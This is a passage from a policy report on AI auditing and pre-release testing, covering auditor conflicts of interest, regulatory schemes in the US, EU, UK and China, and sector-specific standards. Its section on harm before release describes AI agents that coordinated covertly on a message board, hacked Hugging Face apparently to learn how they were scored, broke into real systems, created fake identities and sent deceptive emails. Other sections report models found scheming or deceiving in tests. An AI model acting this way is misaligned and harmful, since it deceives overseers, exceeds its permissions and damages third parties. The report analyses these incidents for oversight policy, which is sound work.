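A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Let *V* be the future fees the auditor expects from a client, and *p* the extra chance of losing the client after an honest bad report. Suppose a regulator rechecks a share *q* of audits and imposes a penalty *P* for a false one. Honesty then pays only if

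*qP* > *pV*

If the client pays $40,000 a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, *V* is $200,000. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $100,000 on average. A regulator that rechecks one audit in five would need a penalty of more than $500,000 to outweigh this loss. If someone other than the client assigns the auditors, a bad report costs the auditor no business and a much smaller penalty is enough. The formula doesn't include professional pride, which also keeps many auditors honest.

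AI evaluators can depend on a company for more than fees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens used in the inquiry. Tokens are the units in which companies charge for use of a model. An evaluator that needs such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though the payment doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

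More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's more detailed rules because their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the rules cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, which can affect even evaluators who charge nothing.

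### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment with this system in 2013. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 factories in the experiment to a new arrangement.

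In the new arrangement, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of negotiating a price with the factory. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time were more honest under the new one, so lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

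The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on them, including closure, once it had accurate reports. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment as policy.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the back-checks. The audits also measured a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. An AI regulator could similarly back-check the impact ratio of a hiring tool or the share of attacks that succeed against an agent. Management audits are harder to back-check, and therefore harder to protect from biased auditors, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment was thorough enough.

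No AI scheme uses the Gujarat arrangement yet. The closest proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which would create a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. According to the proposal, safety claims currently rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose.

### The UK roadmap

The British government has concentrated on the auditors' skills. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from its technology department, DSIT, counted 524 companies offering AI assurance, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It found that the quality of their services was unclear, that auditors lacked training and often could not get the information they needed, and that researchers and companies had few places to develop better tests together.

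DSIT considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the standards for certifying methods and accrediting firms were too few and too new. Certifying a method too early could also suggest that experts agree when they do not. The government promised £11 million for new assurance methods and left AI product certification out of the roadmap.

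A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors need from clients. These are sensible first steps, but none changes who chooses or pays the auditor, which matters because auditors in Gujarat who knew how to measure pollution still gave false readings.

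### Can one scheme secure all four?

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, proposed eight conditions for effective outside assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Avoiding these failures depends largely on the auditors' access, competence and independence, and on who is liable for mistakes, though improving one of these can make another worse.

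An auditor that relies on a company for test results, training records and unreleased models can lose independence, because the company can stop cooperating after a critical report. A legal right of access would remove much of this threat. Technical measures can help too. MINT Research describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Google model while the questions were kept hidden from Google, so Google could not train the model to answer them. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* points out in its title that access alone is not enough. The auditor also has to know what to test, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

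The people who know most about testing advanced AI have often worked for the companies that make it and may want to work there again. Barring them from auditing for several years would make auditors more independent but leave fewer competent ones. The FAA had the same shortage of specialists when it delegated reviews to Boeing's employees. A public body could reduce the problem by paying well and requiring auditors to disclose job offers, but it would still recruit from a small group.

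Liability is probably the hardest to get right. If an auditor owes nothing for a careless certificate, a customer has only the auditor's reputation to rely on. Unlimited liability would drive small assessors out of the market, and the rest might fill their reports with so many exceptions that nobody could use them. A company may also hide problems from its auditor if injured people can later use the audit report in court. Legal protection for certified companies would encourage companies to seek certification, but under a rule like the early Californian one, someone injured by a carelessly built and carelessly certified product might get nothing from the company or its auditor.

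A workable scheme might have a regulator assign accredited auditors and pay them from a levy on AI companies. The auditors would have a legal right to see what they needed, and other experts would repeat a sample of their tests. Auditors would carry insurance and pay for negligence up to a fixed limit. In court, a certificate would count as evidence of care but would not block a claim. Each of these parts already exists in some industry, so they can probably coexist where the product has a defined use and a test that someone else can repeat. When the Illinois audits begin, the developer will still choose the auditor.

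## The most capable general-purpose models: testing before release without a fixed use

The companies that Illinois will audit make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A single model can draft a contract, tutor a child, look for flaws in a bank's software or work for hours as an agent. Its developer can't list in advance everything customers will do with it, so it has no intended purpose in the sense medical regulators use. It also has no clear operating conditions, so an assessor can't draw a fair sample of cases and report a figure like the skin-lesion classifier's 90%. Testers instead look for the worst the model could do, and in most countries the developer can release it without any authority accepting the results.

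### What testers look for

Testers assess whether the model could help someone cause a disaster, usually with biological or chemical weapons or by breaking into computers. They use exam questions, simulated networks for the model to attack, and trials in which people attempt part of a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The developer normally switches off the model's refusals for these tests, because someone who stole the model or a clever user might bypass the refusals.

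A high score in such a test counts against release, which reverses the usual incentive to score well. A company that wants to release its model can get a low score by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts. Suppose a model can break into a test network in 2% of attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so a tester who stops at ten will probably report that it can't break in. An attacker who runs the same model 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once.

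Safeguards, which include refusal training, filters that cut off dangerous conversations, and account bans, need a different kind of test. Specialists attack them for days or weeks, looking especially for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets answers to nearly any forbidden question. If they find none in 200 hours, the safeguards will probably hold against a casual user, but perhaps not against thousands of people working together.

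Testers also study how a model behaves when it works alone. They give the model a job in a simulated company, make it easy to cheat or exceed its permissions, and count how often it does either. This works badly if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

### Claude Opus 4: from threshold to release

Several large developers publish policies that name the capabilities that will lead them to add protection. Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model needed "level 3" protection if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with a system card, the usual name for a developer's safety report. Far more capable models have since replaced Opus 4, but its system card documents each step from the threshold to the decision about protection.

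In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards. The first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had judged beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk.

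A simple pass mark of 2.8 would have cleared the model, but the groups were small, and the published margin on each average was 13 percentage points. If both averages were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic decided it could not rule out the need for level 3 protection and applied it as a precaution. It added filters against questions about such weapons and tightened the security around the model's weights.

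Outsiders also tested the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised against using it even inside Anthropic, because it schemed so often in Apollo's scenarios. Anthropic attributed much of this to a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said that later training had largely fixed it. British and American government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release. None of these testers could veto the release, because the policy left the decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer".

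Apollo's warning was useful, but it was about a version that customers never received. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's late change to MCAS.

A developer can also rewrite its thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Journal* reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

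Shelving a major model is expensive, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's release requirements can stop a release. It is harder to judge whether they are strict enough, because OpenAI set them, ran the tests and could have relaxed them without asking anyone. A shelved model also still exists, and the decision to shelve it would not by itself stop employees from using it.

### Executive Order 14409

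The US government's arrangement for testing frontier models dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack or defend computers. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

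The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. Before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

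Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The order sets no pass mark for release and doesn't specify what should happen if officials think a model is too dangerous. Its benchmark also leaves out biological weapons and deception. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

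On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House discussed it with leading companies the next day but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

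Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either criterion. Developers are supposed to submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch, which should avoid the problem with Apollo's test of Opus 4. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it.

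### How voluntary the review is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without any law from Congress, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

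The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June. The government is also a large customer, and an article in Lawfare argues that agencies can make the review a condition of doing business with them, so the order's denial of any licensing power could be made in good faith and still make little difference.

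These critics are largely right about the effect on companies, since a developer that has seen a competitor's product withdrawn is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. But an ordinary licensing scheme has public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and the published order contains only the deadline. The restriction on Anthropic did not permanently cover its whole range, since the company released a newer Fable model to the public in November.

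At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points, including independent audits, internal controls to stop models from hacking, and a board committee to review progress. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* calls the standards voluntary, and nobody announced a means of enforcing them.

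### Europe, Britain and the American states

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to document them, summarise their training data and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

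A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but a company that finds a way to train with less computing power could build a dangerous model below it. The NSA's benchmark measures ability directly, but only in cybersecurity, and outsiders don't know its threshold.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to send the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. They don't need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that refuses can be fined up to the same maximum as for breaking the high-risk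 rules.

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023. Developers give it early access by agreement, and its staff test models for dangerous capabilities and try to break their safeguards. It can warn a developer but has no legal power to delay a release. In the United States, NIST made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover some frontier developers.

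The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's law also requires independent audits.

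The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against writing particular tests into statute, but a transparency requirement alone would still allow a developer to honestly disclose a serious risk and then release the model.

| Who | What they can do before release | Can they stop a release? |
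|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Test a covered model if the developer agrees | Not under the order; it used export controls on two Anthropic models |
| European Commission | Receive the developer's report and ask for information | No prior approval; it can order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test a model if the developer agrees | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Require safety plans and disclosure | These laws set up no approval of models |
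| Cyberspace Administration of China | Test a public chatbot and review its filing | Yes |
| The developer | Run any test it likes | Yes |

### Harm before release

In 2026 several models caused harm while their makers or other testers were still evaluating them. The best-known case began in early May, when OpenAI's agents were working on security tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model. According to Nolan's summary of an account by two OpenAI researchers, agents that struggled with the tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial attack methods and divided up the work.

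In July the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The first notes had appeared about two months earlier, so better monitoring might have stopped the agents much sooner. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing.

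A misconfigured test can also give a model access to real systems. The security company Irregular accidentally gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during an evaluation, and the model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. By September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation, but that they also discounted evidence that they were not.

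Even the UK AI Security Institute had trouble in its July evaluations, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not separate incidents.

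A review in the last 30 days before release comes too late to prevent such harm, and a model that stays inside the company may never get one. The tests are also inherently risky, because the only sure way to learn whether a model can break into a network is to let it try. Biologists who study dangerous viruses have to work in a secure laboratory from the start. The equivalent here would be a test network with no route to the internet, live monitoring and a person with authority to stop the test. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

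California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The courts may add pressure afterwards. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had also sued the company, alleging that its inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

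Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these events. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion leaves the Commission without authority over the hacks, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The accident involved Hugging Face's real computers, but it does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case where the model was already on sale in the EU, because a provider's duties to manage risks and report incidents continue after release. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of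 both companies as soon as that month, so an official interpretation may follow.

### Proposals for binding tests

Members of Congress have proposed several replacements for the voluntary system. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, which contains the federal plan for twice-yearly audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

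A stronger proposal came from talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

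Senator Maria Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, published her own principles in October. Under them, NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the principles do not yet settle how to enforce the standards.

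In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations also call for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They want models examined before companies deploy them internally as well as before public release. Of these proposals, theirs deals most directly with the Hugging Face problem.

A general power to approve or block models would probably need an act of Congress. President Trump opposes new federal legislation, and developers might challenge such a power as a restriction on free speech.

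An earlier draft of the executive order allowed the government 90 days for its review, but the final order allows 30. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this was shorter than some in the industry had expected, and that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive field. Kristian Stout warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) that even a voluntary review could slow innovation and favour established companies.

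However, delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking can leave attackers with fewer weaknesses to exploit, if trusted partners use the model to find and repair them first. This suggests basing the length of a review on how long the repairs take. Thirty days may be more than enough for a cloud company but far too short for a hospital with old equipment.

A legal power to block releases would be of little use to an agency that could not tell which models to block. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves open what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark.

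The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would be slower and cost more, but would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own auditor. It would also give the government experienced testers before Congress decides whether to make the tests compulsory. An article in Just Security similarly argues that the order rejects mandatory review while creating the benchmark it would need.

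Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to reduce. There is a good case for classifying the benchmark's questions, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. There is much less reason to hide the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. The Center for American Progress says an administration could secretly give early access to its own political party and deny it to the other. The Center would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, a right to go to court and possibly a power for Congress to reverse the decision. Representative Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can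 question its decisions.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. No authority can recall the copies, so a check before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on its developer's computers. Yet the White House framework exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption spares small developers a burden they could hardly manage, although Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Cantwell's standards would cover open models.

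Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap lasts, reviewing only closed models would still give defenders about half a year to fix the weaknesses found with a new model before anyone can download an equally capable one.

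## What the cases show about sector-specific and use-specific standards

No two of the eight schemes check quite the same thing, and only China's sets fixed numerical pass marks.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Pass mark | Later changes | Evidence from use | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | A function that contains a fixed model | The regulator, partly through the maker's staff | Agreed for each project | The maker must assure each retrained version | Hardly any for learned systems | Boeing did not fully reassess MCAS after changing it (hand-written code) |
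| Medical devices (US) | One device for a stated purpose | The FDA | Usually equivalence to an older device | Follow an authorised plan or apply again | Recalls of 60 of 950 devices | Few devices have a registered trial |
| Driverless cars | A vehicle design, or a company's permit in some US states | An authority in Europe, mostly the maker in the US | "Competent and careful" driver (UN rules) | In the US, the maker decides | Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian; Waymo cars passed school buses |
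| Hiring tools (New York) | One tool's selection rates by sex and race | An auditor whom the employer or vendor normally pays | None | New audit every year | 5% of sampled employers had posted an audit | Employers decide whether the law covers them |
| Chatbots (China) | A public service | The company, then officials | 90% clean answers, plus two limits on refusals | The company reassesses after "important" updates | One changed filing and 133 new ones in two months | One score mixes safety with censorship |
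| EU AI Act | A high-risk system for a stated purpose | The provider or a notified body | "Appropriate" accuracy | Reassess after a substantial modification | None before December 2027 | The standards are late |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | A certifier that the company pays | Limits the company sets | Yearly audits | None on whether products are safer | A certified company can release a poor model |
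| Frontier models | A model with no fixed use | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer's own thresholds | The developer decides | Several break-ins in 2026 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing |

Only the rules for aircraft, medical devices and cars are sector-specific. New York's law applies to one use in every industry, and China's rules apply to one kind of technology. Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) contrasted Europe's "horizontal" approach with China's "vertical" one. China's vertical rules are not sector standards, because a chatbot for homework and a chatbot for counselling face the same list of 31 risks.

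Waymo's record is the only strong evidence in these cases that a product is safe in use, and Waymo collected most of it after release. The cases therefore can't prove that sector standards make products safer, but they do let us test the usual argument for such standards, which has four premises: how much error is tolerable depends on the use, a test needs a bounded task, sector regulators know the harms, and those regulators already have the power to act.

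### Tolerable error depends on the use

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that horizontal standards cannot set meaningful performance thresholds for every sector. The share of bad cases that a program for moderating online comments can acceptably miss would be unacceptable in one that helps doctors diagnose patients. An article in Network Law Review adds that users differ in expertise and in how much control they have over a system, so the best way to reduce a risk also varies.

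The cases strongly support setting standards by sector and use, because no single error rate would make sense for both aircraft and eye screening. Regulators expect a "major" failure in an aircraft no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The FDA authorised IDx-DR although it missed about one in eight people with the eye disease it screens for, which may be acceptable when many patients skip their eye examinations.

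But tolerable error also varies within a sector. Aviation has five assurance levels for software, and medicine is at least as varied. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural networks that detect disease in images. One finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it against six kinds of deliberate image tampering, each at three strengths. The other finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Different researchers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it still worked on a different population.

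Two research teams made these choices, and a hospital might well want both tests for both programs. Still, a standard for "AI in medicine" would leave most of the test plan undecided. The premise supports use-specific standards more strongly than sector-specific ones.

### A test needs a bounded task

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why older methods of testing AI fit general-purpose models badly. A program built for one task has known right answers to test against. Its inputs are limited, so a tester can cover them reasonably well, and a second tester with the same data should get the same result. A language model learns to predict missing words, but customers buy it for other jobs. Its score on a general benchmark may be a poor measure of how well it does those jobs, especially after the customer has added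 instructions or trained it further.

IDx-DR had a bounded task, and its trial produced figures that a doctor can interpret. China's rules show that a regulator can also set numerical standards for an unbounded task, but a chatbot's 90% score depends on which questions its maker puts in the question bank.

Particular dangers are an exception. Whether a model can break into a given test network is a well-defined question, even though the model's uses are open-ended. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: rules about uses are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with biological weapons probably meets all three, since it makes little sense to wait until a model is used that way and then regulate the use.

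They also warn that companies design around technical rules. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be no safer. A threshold based on computing power gives AI developers a similar incentive to design around it.

### Sector regulators know the harms

In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Nicole Foster told a Canadian parliamentary committee that horizontal AI legislation was "a bit of a fool's errand". She argued that how to manage a risk depends on the data and the people involved, and that sector regulators already have that expertise.

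Regulators know a lot where companies have to report incidents. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures because federal rules require crash reports, and researchers can study medical device recalls because the FDA keeps a database. But regulators can still miss problems in the areas they oversee. Austin's school district, not a regulator, caught Waymo's cars passing school buses. Key FAA engineers said they did not know about Boeing's change to MCAS, and New York's consumer protection department learned little about hiring software by waiting for complaints.

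The sectors that experts consider most vulnerable don't always get the most official attention either. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal documents on AI from 2020 to January 2026, then compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. Finance and healthcare were rated highly vulnerable but got less attention than public administration and national security. This is weak evidence of a gap in protection because the collection includes proposals that never became law. It also mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI, so much of the law on medical devices would be missing.

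### They already have the power to act

Supporters of this premise disagree on most other things. *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that existing US agencies can already study and regulate particular uses of AI. According to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), the White House told Congress in March 2026 to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to make AI rules.

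The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research organisation, is more doubtful. It found that the UK already had many parts of a good system, but thought regulators needed new powers, more resources and a statutory basis to make those parts work together.

The cases fit the institute's view better. California could suspend Cruise's permits, but Austin had no permit to suspend when Waymo's cars passed school buses. New York's department rarely used its power, and the FDA is unsure whether its powers are enough for generative AI.

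### Objections to sector standards

A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same general-purpose model. If hidden text in a document can make the model ignore its instructions, three regulators would each have to discover the same fault, and perhaps none of them could order the developer to fix it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 25 of the 101 legal and policy instruments it examined govern a single sector. These instruments rely on regulatory relationships that predate general-purpose models, which limits whom they reach. For example, a regulator may be able to instruct a bank but not the company that supplies the bank's model.

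One approach is to test the model once for faults that would affect every customer, then test each product for its own use. But buyers might stop after the first step. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks could treat the government's voluntary model tests as a seal of inspection. Those tests concern hacking, so a model that passes could still assess loans badly.

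Other uses have no obvious regulator. A chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a friend is usually neither a medical device nor a school product. Bisconti and Galisai warn that when two authorities oversee the same system, each may assume the other is responsible. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the study of general-purpose AI had no sectoral instruments. The sensible response is a general law that applies where no sector rule does, and even Foster thought such a backstop would be needed.

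Companies complain most about duplicate rules. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that build AI. A healthcare company said its imaging tools clearly fell under medical-device law, but adding a language component made its obligations unclear. Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and one medical technology company put certification at more than €200,000. These figures are the companies' own estimates, and Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of an industry association. But the complaint is plausible for a company with 15 employees. It is a reason to merge overlapping rules, as the EU has begun to do for machinery, and the merged rule could be a sector standard. Companies already used to medical-device rules expected less trouble than newcomers did.

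The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to judge the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models. It cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that regulates American brokers under federal oversight, as one example. The objection is right for frontier risks, which transport and medicines regulators are not the natural bodies to judge. But for a program that sorts patients, knowing what a missed emergency looks like matters more than understanding AI. The regulator can borrow model testers from a central body such as NIST or the UK AI Security Institute, if there is funding for enough of them.

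Relying on industry for expertise makes capture more likely, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Kilian and colleagues report that large companies dominate Europe's AI standards committees, and that big American technology and consulting firms often make up the majority. Smaller companies described the discussions as "one-sided". These committees write horizontal standards, so covering many sectors does not prevent capture. The risk could be greater in a narrow sector if nearly everyone who understands the product works for one of its makers.

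Public funding for independent committee members would help, as would letting everyone read the drafts and the finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards must be free to read, and ISO and IEC sued the European Commission that December to defend their copyright. At the usual €100 to €300 each, the 35 or so standards planned for the AI Act would cost a critic €3,500 to €10,500. The best protection is probably for a public regulator to set the thresholds and leave the test methods to the committee.

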